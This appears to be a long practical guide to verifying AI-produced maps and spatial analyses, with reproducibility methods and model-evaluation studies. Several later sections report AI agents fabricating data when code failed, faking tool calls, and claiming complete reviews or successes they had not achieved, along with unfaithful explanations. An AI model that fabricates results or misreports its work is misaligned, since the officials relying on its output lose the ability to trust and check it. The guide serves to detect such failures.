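In January, the Missoula office of the US National Weather Service posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. It gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and predicted that the stronger gusts would miss "Whata Bod", just to the south. Mellen reported in the Washington Post (*‘Whata Bod’*) that neither place exists and that several other names on the map were wrong. The agency confirmed that the office had used AI to create the base map, the background on which it displayed the forecast. The forecast itself may have been sound, so it helps to ask where every layer of a map came from, including the background. Looking up the town names in an atlas would have caught the error.

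In May, DeKalb County in Georgia sent out a satellite map of recent suspected arsons. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found roads in the wrong places and a street name containing shapes that only resembled letters. Nobody has established whether AI produced the map. The interim fire chief said he didn't know exactly how it was made but thought someone had taken an image from Google. Two experts said the mistakes were typical of AI, but experts told the newspaper they couldn't be certain. One of them asked Microsoft's Copilot for a map of the fires and got a very convincing-looking picture with similar mistakes. The county's GIS department, which had no part in the first map, drew the replacement, but some local news organisations had already published the faulty one. Comparing a single road junction with a street map would have been enough to expose the errors.

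In July, a US State Department slide at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro named six African countries: Nigeria, Mozambique, Uganda, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Cameroon. The lines linking the names to the map all pointed to the wrong place, according to CNN (2026). The line for Nigeria, a coastal country, pointed to the Sahara. Reuters found a watermark in the image that signals the use of OpenAI's tools, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post, *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*. OpenAI said it was investigating. The department blamed a team member who had hastily altered the slides just before the talk. The watermark doesn't show whether the model or the team member placed the labels. Since all six were wrong, checking any one of them against an atlas would have revealed the problem.

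### Inspecting a map in eight steps

The steps below start with faults that rule out the whole map and end with details that you can check only with the table or the source files. The DeKalb map fails at the second step, and the Idaho and Africa maps fail at the third.

1. Check the extent and orientation. The map should cover the whole county, and the official should know which way is north. A flood zone that stops along a straight line probably marks the edge of the data, not the edge of the flooding.
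2. Find five known places, such as bridges and road junctions, and compare their positions with a street map. It is best to choose them before opening the assistant's map, with one near each corner of the county and one in the middle. The same shift at all five again suggests mismatched coordinate systems, while corners that are off in different directions suggest a stretched or rotated map. (Measuring smaller errors takes surveyed check points and an RMSE.)
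3. Compare labels with locations. Every name should exist, and it should be next to the right place. If the assistant attached the names in the wrong order, each dot is on a real school and each name belongs to a real school, but they don't go together. Checking only the spelling would miss this.
4. Compare the number of features with the table. If the table lists 62 schools at risk, the map should show 62 dots. Two schools on one site can look like a single dot, so it helps to count by township, or to have the GIS software count the features in the layer.
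5. Read the legend and the units. Every colour on the map should appear in the legend, which should also make clear whether the numbers are schools or percentages, and metres or feet. The scale bar needs a test against a known distance. If the assistant drew the bar in Web Mercator metres, two junctions 10 kilometres apart will measure about 13.2 kilometres.
6. Look at the class breaks, which are the values at which one colour changes to the next.
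7. Look for missing data shown as zero. A township without flood data should have its own colour, such as grey. If it has the same colour as a township with no schools at risk, people will take it for a safe one. The official can find the blank rows in the table and check how the map shows them.
8. Check the date and source of each layer. The map should state which edition of the flood map and of the school register it uses. If it doesn't, the drawing code should at least name the files.

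A map that passes these checks can still put individual schools on the wrong side of the 100-metre line, so the official also needs to run the checks on the numbers. If the assistant classified the flooded area from a satellite image, the official needs to test the map against a sample of check points.

### Four correct maps with different messages

The class breaks take the most judgement, because a map can have every value right and still mislead. Suppose the assistant draws a choropleth map, which colours whole areas according to a value, of six townships in three shades. The last four columns show each township's shade on four versions of the map.

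| Township | Schools | At risk | Share at risk | Counts, equal steps | Shares, equal steps | Shares, two townships per shade | Shares, breaks at 3% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 100 | 8 | 8% | dark | light | dark | dark |
| Birch | 50 | 3 | 6% | light | light | medium | dark |
| Cedar | 40 | 2 | 5% | light | light | medium | dark |
| Dale | 25 | 1 | 4% | light | light | light | medium |
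| Elm | 50 | 1 | 2% | light | light | light | light |
| Fern | 4 | 2 | 50% | light | dark | dark | dark |

The first map colours the townships by raw counts, and Ash stands out because it has the most schools. The second uses shares, and only Fern stands out. Counts are more useful for deciding how many schools in each township need flood defences, while shares show where a school is most likely to be at risk. But shares are unstable when the total is small. If the assistant is wrong about one school in Fern, the township's share changes by 25 percentage points.

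The last three maps show the same shares. The first divides the range from 2% to 50% into three equal steps of 16 points, which puts five of the six townships in the lowest step. The second puts two townships in each shade (quantile classification), so Ash at 8% looks as badly affected as Fern at 50%. The third has breaks at 3% and 5%, which makes four townships dark, so it looks like there is an emergency across most of the area.

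Lopsided values like these are common. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) used real US statistics for the test maps in *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines*, and 87.4% of the maps had a skewed distribution. When they redrew the maps with different class breaks, they left out the questions about clusters and trends, because new breaks can change the visible pattern and therefore the right answer.

To check the breaks, the official can ask for the table of values and a second map with different breaks. If the two maps would lead her to different decisions, she should decide from the table.

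### Whether a model can do the inspection

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so the official could upload the map and ask what is wrong with it. Researchers already use such models as judges. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 53 tasks that each ended in a map. It placed each agent's map beside a correct one in a single image and had GPT-4o score the match from 0 to 100. The score covered both the accuracy of the data and the style of the map, and GPT-4o scored every pair three times.

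The best agent averaged 79.0. (It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to the text and on Claude 3.5 according to the tables.) It scored only 46.1% for settings, roughly the share of the expert's steps for which it ended up using the right tool with equivalent settings. Some of the other settings may have been harmless, or the judge may have overlooked their effects. We can't tell which, because Yu and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4o's scores with human experts' scores. The three repeats measure only the judge's consistency.

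GPT-4o does seem to detect complete failures. When the agents had to follow a fixed plan and couldn't react to errors, none of them averaged more than 4 points.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge on scientific figures rather than maps, comparing its scores with human scores for 120 model outputs. GPT-4o reliably detected which visual errors occurred but consistently underrated how serious they were. If it judges maps the same way, it might notice a misplaced road and still approve the map.

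Pothuri and colleagues filtered out forum threads about map display and scored only data files, partly because they consider model judges an indirect measure of correctness. They leave open the problem of how to score outputs that are only maps.

The official's task is also harder than GPT-4o's was, because she has no correct map to put beside the assistant's. The model would have to read the map on its own, which GPT-4o does badly. *OmniMapBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models with 2,096 questions about 1,603 maps, from floor plans to topographic maps. GPT-4o answered 31.5% correctly, the second-lowest score. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 75.0% overall but only 62.9% on questions that took several steps of reasoning. In *MapVerse* (2026), which tested ten models on 1,025 real maps, the models also fell short on complex spatial reasoning, though they did fairly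 well at classification.

Wei and colleagues asked 22 models multiple-choice questions on 2,400 artificial choropleth maps, such as which of two regions has the higher value or how many clusters there are. The models saw only the map, only the data, or both. Four geographic information science students answered the questions for 600 of the maps without seeing the data.

| | Map only | Data only | Map and data |
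|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.3% | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.1% | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| Students | 92.9% | – | – |
| Guessing | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.6% |

All three models do much better when they are given the data along with the map than with the map alone. But GPT-5.5 and Claude did about equally well without the map, which suggests that they took most of their answers from the data. That is a problem when checking whether the map agrees with the data. If the assistant coloured a township wrongly, a model that reads the value from the file may report that the map is correct.

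With the map alone, GPT-5.5 correctly answered only 42.8% of the questions that involved matching regions to values. The students answered 83.7% correctly, their lowest score on any type of question, so people are also better off taking exact values from the table.

Models have particular trouble with some of the eight steps. *FRIEDA* (2025) sorted the errors that models made in reading maps. About 24% came from failing to match scales and shared features across several maps. Comparing the assistant's flood zone with the official one requires this kind of matching. Another 16% were mistakes about spatial relations, such as placing one region inside another when it only touched the boundary. Misreading scales accounted for about 10%, and misreading labels for 9%.

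A model may also answer from what it learned in training. In *MapIQ* (2025), models did worse on maps about less familiar themes. When Wei and colleagues replaced their anonymous regions with real American ones, the map-only score of one model, Kimi K2.5, rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Such background knowledge could help a model catch the error on the State Department's slide, which puts Nigeria in the Sahara, but it is unlikely to help with a small school at the edge of the county.

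These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may read maps better. The official can test whichever model she has by adding errors to a few copies of the map. She might swap two labels, remove ten dots and colour a township with missing data as if its value were zero, then see whether the model finds the changes. If it misses them, its approval of the original map is very weak evidence that the map is correct.

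Even a model that fails this test may be useful for narrow jobs whose results are easy to verify. For example, it could copy out every place name on the map for a colleague to check against an official list. The model should work from the image, not from a written description. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost about a third of its accuracy when it had to answer from its own description of each map.

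If the assistant has supplied the data file, ordinary GIS software can count the dots, list the blank values and report the extent of each layer more reliably than a vision-language model can. The official still has to look at the finished map, because the drawing code can leave out a layer or attach the wrong legend to correct data.

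## Repeating the analysis

A colleague who reruns the assistant's saved script should get the same list of schools and the same map. But if the script measured in Web Mercator or left out zone A, the new list will be wrong in the same way. A repetition can reveal more if more of the work is done differently.

| Repetition | Errors it catches | Errors it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Run the saved code again | The code doesn't produce the delivered result, or needs a file that nobody kept | Every mistake in the code, the data and the interpretation of the question |
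| Ask the same assistant again | Mistakes that the model makes only some of the time | Mistakes that it makes nearly every time, and errors in the data |
| Recompute by another method or in other software | A wrong projection, a short buffer, a join that loses rows | Outdated data, and a wrong choice of flood zones if both versions use it |
| Have someone start from the question alone | A wrong choice of data, a misreading of the question | An unclear question, errors in the official data |

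### What to save for a rerun

The first kind of repetition is what Konkol, Kray and Pfeiffer, in *Computational reproducibility in geoscientific papers*, call computational reproducibility: rerunning an analysis with its original code. For the county's analysis, that takes more than the script. The official should ask the assistant to save:

- the original data files, with their source, edition and download date, because the web address may lead to a newer flood map next year
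- the CRS of each layer, and any conversion between systems
- one script that goes from the original files to the final table
- the versions of the software and its libraries
- the settings, such as the buffer distance, the spatial predicate and the zone codes, including any that the assistant left at their defaults
- the random seeds, which are the starting numbers that make a program draw the same "random" sample again
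- the prompts, including follow-up messages, and the exact name of the model with the date of the run.

The script doesn't need the last item to run, but anyone who wants to ask the assistant again does.

Library versions matter because GeoPandas relies on other software for some of its work. Pothuri and colleagues list the versions of GeoPandas (1.1.3) and QGIS (4.0.2), and also of PROJ (9.6.0), which converts coordinates, and GEOS (3.13.1), which compares shapes. A different version of PROJ can use a different conversion and shift the schools slightly. Pothuri and colleagues ran everything in a container, a package that holds the software in fixed versions.

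*NORA* (2026), which describes an AI agent for spatial research, cites the criticism that reproducibility efforts focus on the analysis and neglect how researchers obtained their data. The agent therefore has a separate component for downloads, which records where each file came from and checks it.

Geographers have had trouble repeating analyses for years. *Map Reproducibility in Geoscientific Publications* (Koukouraki and Kray, 2023) reports an attempt to reproduce maps from published papers, which collected 27 candidates and reproduced four. The other maps may still have been right, since a single missing file can prevent a rerun. *Insights from Two Surveys on the Reproducibility and Replicability of Geographic Research* (Kedron, Holler and Bardin) also concludes from earlier attempts that many studies are not fully reproducible.

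Rules about sharing data and code have helped less than one might hope. The *International Journal of Geographical Information Science* introduced a sharing policy in August 2019. *The computational reproducibility of articles* (Kedron, Li and Liu, 2026) audited 351 of the articles the journal published from 2020 to 2024. *NORA* cites this audit when it calls compliance with journals' sharing policies inconsistent.

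Enforcing reproducibility guidelines seems to help. *Reproducible research and GIScience* (Nüst, Granell and colleagues, 2018) assessed papers from AGILE, a European conference on geographic information. AGILE issued guidelines in 2019, and a committee now tries to reproduce every accepted full paper. *Improving Reproducibility of GIScience Publications* (Granell, Ostermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidelines and reviews measurably improved how reproducible the papers could be. It compared AGILE with another conference series, GIScience, which had made no similar changes. The county could follow AGILE's example by having a colleague run the script before the official accepts the list, since requiring the assistant to save the script doesn't ensure that it works.

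### How a clean rerun exposes invented results

A rerun can also show that the assistant reported numbers it never calculated. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to write the code and reproduce the numerical results. The best agent scored 34%, and no agent fully reproduced any paper's results.

In several tasks, the agents invented data. They wrote plausible simulation code, but when it crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly, they filled the output file with typed-in values, rough approximations or fitted curves instead of finding the cause. The instructions forbade this, but the files had the required format, so the invented data was hard to detect from the files alone. In one condensed matter task, the agent wrote what looked like a complete simulation, but the scripts that made the figures used a simple formula with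 typed-in constants instead, and several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

The county's assistant could do the same if its spatial join kept crashing. It might write a table of 400 schools with believable distances, 62 of them at or under 100 metres. A clean rerun tests for this:

1. A colleague copies the script and the original data into an empty folder, without any of the assistant's output or intermediate files.
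2. The colleague runs the script, which should create the table. If it stops because it can't find a file called "distances_final", the distances came from somewhere else.
3. The colleague compares the new table with the delivered one, row by row.
4. The colleague renames the flood file and runs the script again. It should now fail.

The fourth step is meant to catch scripts with invented numbers typed into them. These scripts pass the first three steps because they write the same numbers every time, as the physics agent's figure scripts would have done. A script like this can also pass the fourth step if it opens the flood file but doesn't use its data. To check for this, the colleague can delete the flood polygons around one town from a copy of the file, rerun the script on that copy, and see whether the town's distances change.

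Qiu and colleagues found that the agents almost never traced an odd or missing result back to its cause, and rarely tested their code on a simple case with a known answer. The official therefore shouldn't assume that the assistant has done these checks.

### Asking the same assistant again

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each one is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer. Pothuri and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for all six of their models, but they say that others may still not get identical outputs. The companies that host the models don't let users set a random seed, and they may update a model without changing its name.

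Answers can vary even if the model stays the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is in. If "within" and "dwithin" are almost equally probable at some point in the script, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one the model writes, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

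Engineers can prevent this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made the additions independent of batch size for one open model in September 2025. The outputs were identical in 1,000 runs, but the server did about 61.5% less work in the same time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that fixing the random seed isn't always enough to get identical outputs.

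Iwaniak and Kaczmarek warn that spatial agents can produce different results for the same question. They found results more predictable when a task followed a fixed workflow, although this gives the agent less freedom. A county that updates its list every year would therefore do better to rerun a checked script than to ask for a new one.

Variation is useful for checking, though. Suppose the official asks the same question in five new chats and gets 62, 62, 58, 62 and 47 schools. If the question has only one right answer, at least two of the three different numbers are wrong. The scripts show that the script that returned 58 measured in Web Mercator and the one that returned 47 left out zone A. The official now knows that the request should name the coordinate system and the zone codes.

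The three runs that found 62 are weak evidence that 62 is right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how closely errors match when small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9 in three of four comparisons and 0.73 in the fourth. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together perfectly.) At 0.9, averaging even a hundred answers would reduce the typical error by only about 5%, since √(0.9 + 0.1/100) is 0.95. The assistant computes its answer instead of estimating it, so the figure may not apply to the school analysis, but a model that tends to choose the wrong projection will probably choose it again.

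### Counting the schools without a buffer

To check the buffer, somebody can count the schools without drawing one. The idea is to measure each school's distance to the flood zone on the ellipsoid, the slightly flattened globe that represents the Earth's shape, and count the schools at 100 metres or less:

1. Start with the original school register and flood map, not with layers that the assistant has cleaned or filtered. Choose the zone codes from the map's own documentation.
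2. Give every school inside the zone a distance of 0.
3. Place points along the edge of the zone, one at each corner and one every metre between corners, and convert them to longitude and latitude.
4. For each school outside the zone, calculate the geodesic distance to all the points nearby and keep the shortest.
5. Count the schools with a distance of 100 metres or less.

Using points instead of a continuous line hardly affects the result. The closest spot on the edge is never more than half a metre from a point, so a true distance of 100 metres is measured as at most √(100² + 0.5²), or 100.001 metres. The colleague can test the distance function against Karney's geodesics first. PostGIS can also measure distances on the ellipsoid without the points.

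This method doesn't use a flat map for measuring, a buffer or a buffer-based join, so it can't repeat the assistant's mistakes in those steps. The two counts should agree, except perhaps for a school just under 100 metres from a corner of the zone, where the assistant's buffer falls up to 12 centimetres short.

Suppose the assistant lists 58 schools and a recount gives 62. The four extra schools are 79, 84, 90 and 97 metres from the zone. In Web Mercator, those distances become 104, 111, 119 and 128 metres, so all four fall outside the assistant's buffer. The assistant missed no schools closer than 76 metres. This pattern suggests the buffer is about a quarter too short.

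If both methods list the same 62 schools, both can still be wrong, because they use the same register and flood map. For example, if the flood file has the wrong CRS label, the recount will also convert it to the wrong place.

### Finding the step where two versions diverge

When two versions disagree, comparing their intermediate results is quicker than reading both scripts. Each script prints the number of rows and a total after every step. In this example, the assistant has found 47 schools and the recount 62:

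| After this step | Assistant | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Read the schools | 400 | 400 |
| Keep those with coordinates | 400 | 400 |
| Read the flood polygons | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Select the flood zone | 610 | 840 |
| Add up its area | 118 km² | 163 km² |
| Find the schools inside | 33 | 43 |
| Find those outside but within 100 metres | 14 | 19 |
| Count all the schools at risk | 47 | 62 |

Every line from the fourth onwards differs, but only the fourth needs an explanation because the later differences follow from it. The assistant kept 230 fewer polygons there, and the missing ones are all coded as zone A.

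A join that loses as many schools as it repeats leaves the row count unchanged, but it will almost certainly change the total number of pupils. A wrong CRS label changes neither figure, so the scripts should also print the area or the extent after each conversion.

In a long analysis, the colleague can start by comparing the two versions at the middle step. If they agree after step 22 of 43, the difference arose later, and the colleague next compares them halfway through the remaining steps. Six comparisons are enough to find the step where the versions first differ, as long as the difference stays visible in later totals.

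The comparison shows where the versions diverge but not which one is right. The official has to decide whether zone A counts.

### What a second model's agreement is worth

The official could ask an assistant from another company instead of a colleague. Suppose each assistant gets the right count for 800 of 1,000 questions like the county's, and a wrong count is equally likely to be any of 20 numbers.

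If their errors are independent, both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, or on 640 questions. Both are wrong on 40, and they give the same wrong count on one in 20 of those, or two questions. So they agree on 642 questions and are wrong on two of them.

Suppose instead that each is still right on 800 questions, but both are wrong on the same question three times as often as independence predicts. In those cases, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

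| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 38 | 48 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2 | 72 |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 9% |

With shared errors, a matching answer is about 30 times as likely to be wrong. The official would also see agreement more often, on 792 questions instead of 642, and might take this as a sign that the assistants are reliable.

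*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. For a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A count of schools can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two assistants should less often reach the same wrong count by chance, but they will still do so if they make the same mistake in method.

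Asking more models helps less than it seems because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The nine-model panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

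Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can still underestimate how often all the models in a large group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A calculation based on the pairs predicted 2.3%. Because 17 cases are few, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

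Shared errors affect numerical answers too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in forecasting crowds. In Han and colleagues' flood task, all six models chose the same wrong threshold, so a vote among them would have selected it too.

### Programs that share a mistake in geometry

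These studies mostly compared answers, but the programs that models write also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) showed this by repeating a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 students independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students' programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron and colleagues gave the original instructions to coding agents, which produced 48 programs good enough to test. They ran each program on a million random cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of those cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

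Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that covers them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 covers all three. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

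Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority result of every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting also couldn't remove the shared mistake, so the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

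*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes programs fail differently. Twelve models solved 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. Taking the majority result of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share of the possible gain was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so rewording the question for the same assistant is a poor way to get an independent answer. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. For the county, a school exactly on the boundary would be an edge case.

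Repeating the analysis in a different form can help somewhat. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming tasks into precise logical statements. When the models wrote two versions in the same formal language, two wrong versions meant the same thing in 25.2% of cases on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When they used a different language for each version, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

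The official can apply both findings by giving another company's assistant the original question and files, without the first assistant's script, and telling it to measure distances instead of drawing a buffer. If the lists differ, the official can investigate why. Even if they match, someone who knows the data and the flood zones still needs to check the data and the choice of zones.

### Starting from the question alone

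The most independent way to repeat the analysis, which also takes the most time, is to give a colleague who knows GIS the original question and the reason for asking it, but not the assistant's files, script or answer. The colleague finds the data, chooses the flood zones, decides what counts as a school and does the analysis. To save time, the colleague can limit the analysis to one or two townships, chosen to include both kinds of flood zone.

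This can expose mistakes that all the other repetitions share. The colleague might find a newer flood map on the federal agency's website, or include a private school missing from the register. If the official had told both assistants to use only zone AE, their lists might be identical, and only someone who hadn't seen that instruction would be likely to include zone A.

But people also make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students worked at two universities and didn't communicate, yet their programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the instructions were hard to interpret. An official and a colleague who learned GIS from the same textbook may both read "within 100 metres of a school" as a distance from the point marking the school on the map, even though the money is meant to protect the whole site.

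It helps if the colleague, before seeing the assistant's list, writes down every choice that the question left open. The official can then settle each choice, add the decisions to the request and have both versions run again. Any remaining differences are probably errors, and the intermediate counts will show where they began.

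## Asking for the working: what a model's account shows

Asking an assistant how it got its answer takes a minute, while repeating the analysis may take a colleague an afternoon. For the county, the assistant might reply, "I reprojected both layers to a metric CRS, drew a 100-metre buffer around the flood zone and found 58 schools inside it." Models sometimes describe steps they never ran, so the assistant may not have done this, even though a competent analyst would.

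### The record and the explanation

The assistant's reply is an explanation, which the model writes. The software around the model saves the run record during the analysis, however the model describes the work later. This table sets the explanation beside the record of the same run:

| Explanation | Run record |
|---|---|
| "I loaded the schools and the flood zone" | Read 400 schools and 840 flood polygons, both in EPSG:3857 |
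| "I reprojected both layers to a metric CRS" | No such step |
| "I drew a 100-metre buffer" | Buffer of 100, in the units of EPSG:3857 |
| "I found 58 schools" | The join returned 58 rows |

EPSG:3857 is the code for Web Mercator. Both files were in that projection and the script never converted them, so the buffer reached only 76 metres on the ground and missed four schools. Asking "Was the CRS metric?" wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because Web Mercator uses metres.

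The false statement doesn't have to be a deliberate lie. Descriptions of buffer analyses usually mention a conversion, so a model describing its own analysis is likely to mention one too.

The record needs careful reading too, because the model writes the messages that the script prints. A line that prints "Reprojected to UTM" will do so whether or not anything was converted. The script gives better evidence if it reads the CRS from the layer and prints that. Even then, the assistant may have used the GeoPandas command that only changes the label, so the script should also print the layer's extent. For a county at 74° west, the coordinates are around −8.2 million and 5.0 million in Web Mercator, but around 580,000 and 4.5 million in the local UTM grid. If the label changes and the coordinates don't, the script has not converted the layer.

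A step can also run but do less than a reader would infer from its log message. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, list 28 incidents from AI systems that their group built for Earth-science data. In one, an agent requested a weather record covering all months. The software found a saved copy and reported success, but the copy covered only June to August. The message didn't include the months, so the agent used the short record as the baseline for comparing climate models.

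In rare cases, agents have tampered with the record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The county's assistant has much less reason to do this, but a log the official downloads from the system is still better evidence than one the assistant pastes into its reply.

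### Reports of work that never happened

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents claim to have done work that they haven't. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a payments program before its release or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task came with a set of files small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers used the record of tool calls to find out which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

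| Outcome | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 32.1% |
| It skipped a file and disclosed the gap | 13.3% |
| It skipped a file and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| It skipped a file and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and four out of five of those runs ended with a misleading report. The share of these incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents had been asked to say how they scoped their review, so asking for a statement of coverage isn't enough to get an accurate one.

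Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%.

Dividing the work among several agents helped only with coverage. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to helper agents, more runs covered every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

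The 67.9% figure doesn't apply to a county with one school file and one flood file. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding, partly because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also used a language model to judge the wording of each report. The county's task would be similar to theirs if its flood map came in 30 separate files. The official could then count the files the script opened instead of relying on the words "all flood maps reviewed".

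False claims are also common in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that agents had written for software developers with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. The developers had agreed to share their sessions and worked on public projects, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

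Yang and colleagues also studied what such claims look like, using 339 that the agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. The last column of the table shows how each type might appear in the county's analysis.

| Type of false claim | Share | Example from software | What it could look like for the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after sending the work to the wrong place | "The whole flood zone is included", when the script selected only zone AE |
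| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 items on a to-do list that held ten | "All 400 schools have coordinates", when the log shows 388 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Blaming one component for a fault without isolating it | "The four missing schools are due to rounding", with no test |
| Evidence from the wrong object or version | 8.3% | A healthy service that was still running the old code | "The area matches", when the check ran on an earlier script |

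Some claims fall under two types, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The shares describe only false claims that somebody noticed, and the mix of types may be different among those that nobody noticed.

Such claims can appear alongside real work. In one case, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and filtered its output to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean". The line showed only that the program had run and changed nothing. It could still have found errors, and a later check did find one. Similarly, a spatial script that finishes without a warning may still have produced wrong results.

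### Where each number came from

Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a climate service that answers questions about particular places. For an inland city, it stated that the nearest coastline was "approximately 392 kilometres" away. The model had produced that number itself, since none of the data supplied to it contained the distance. The number was roughly right, and in the answer it looked the same as the numbers that did come from data.

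An AI assistant can give an exact figure such as "392" without having measured anything, so the official has to ask where the figure came from and then check that source.

A number can appear in the assistant's files and still not support the claim it is used for. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, checking 256 numerical claims by hand against the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that searched only for the value would have accepted between 87% and 95% of these misplaced numbers.

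The county's rule checks can cause the same confusion. Suppose the assistant runs the analysis with a 100-metre buffer and gets 62 schools, then with a 200-metre buffer and gets 79. If its summary says that 79 schools lie within 100 metres, a search of the log will still find 79, so the official has to check that the number comes from the 100-metre run.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does this automatically for some numbers. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for 0.4583. The program certifies a number only if the labels fit well enough and the real value scores higher than all ten altered ones.

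The human checkers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But the program certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and the checkers could also trace most of the others (57% in one sample and 72% in another). So if the official can't find the source of a number, the next step is to ask for it rather than assume that the assistant made the number up.

### Whether an explanation gives the real reasons

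The record can show that the script selected only zone AE, but the official has only the assistant's explanation for why it did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered in producing the answer and correctly describes how they affected it. A faithful explanation doesn't have to list every calculation inside the model.

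Nobody can look up a model's reasons, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In the most common test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

An early version of this test, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, used a pattern as the hint. As Barez and colleagues recount, the correct answer to each example question in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

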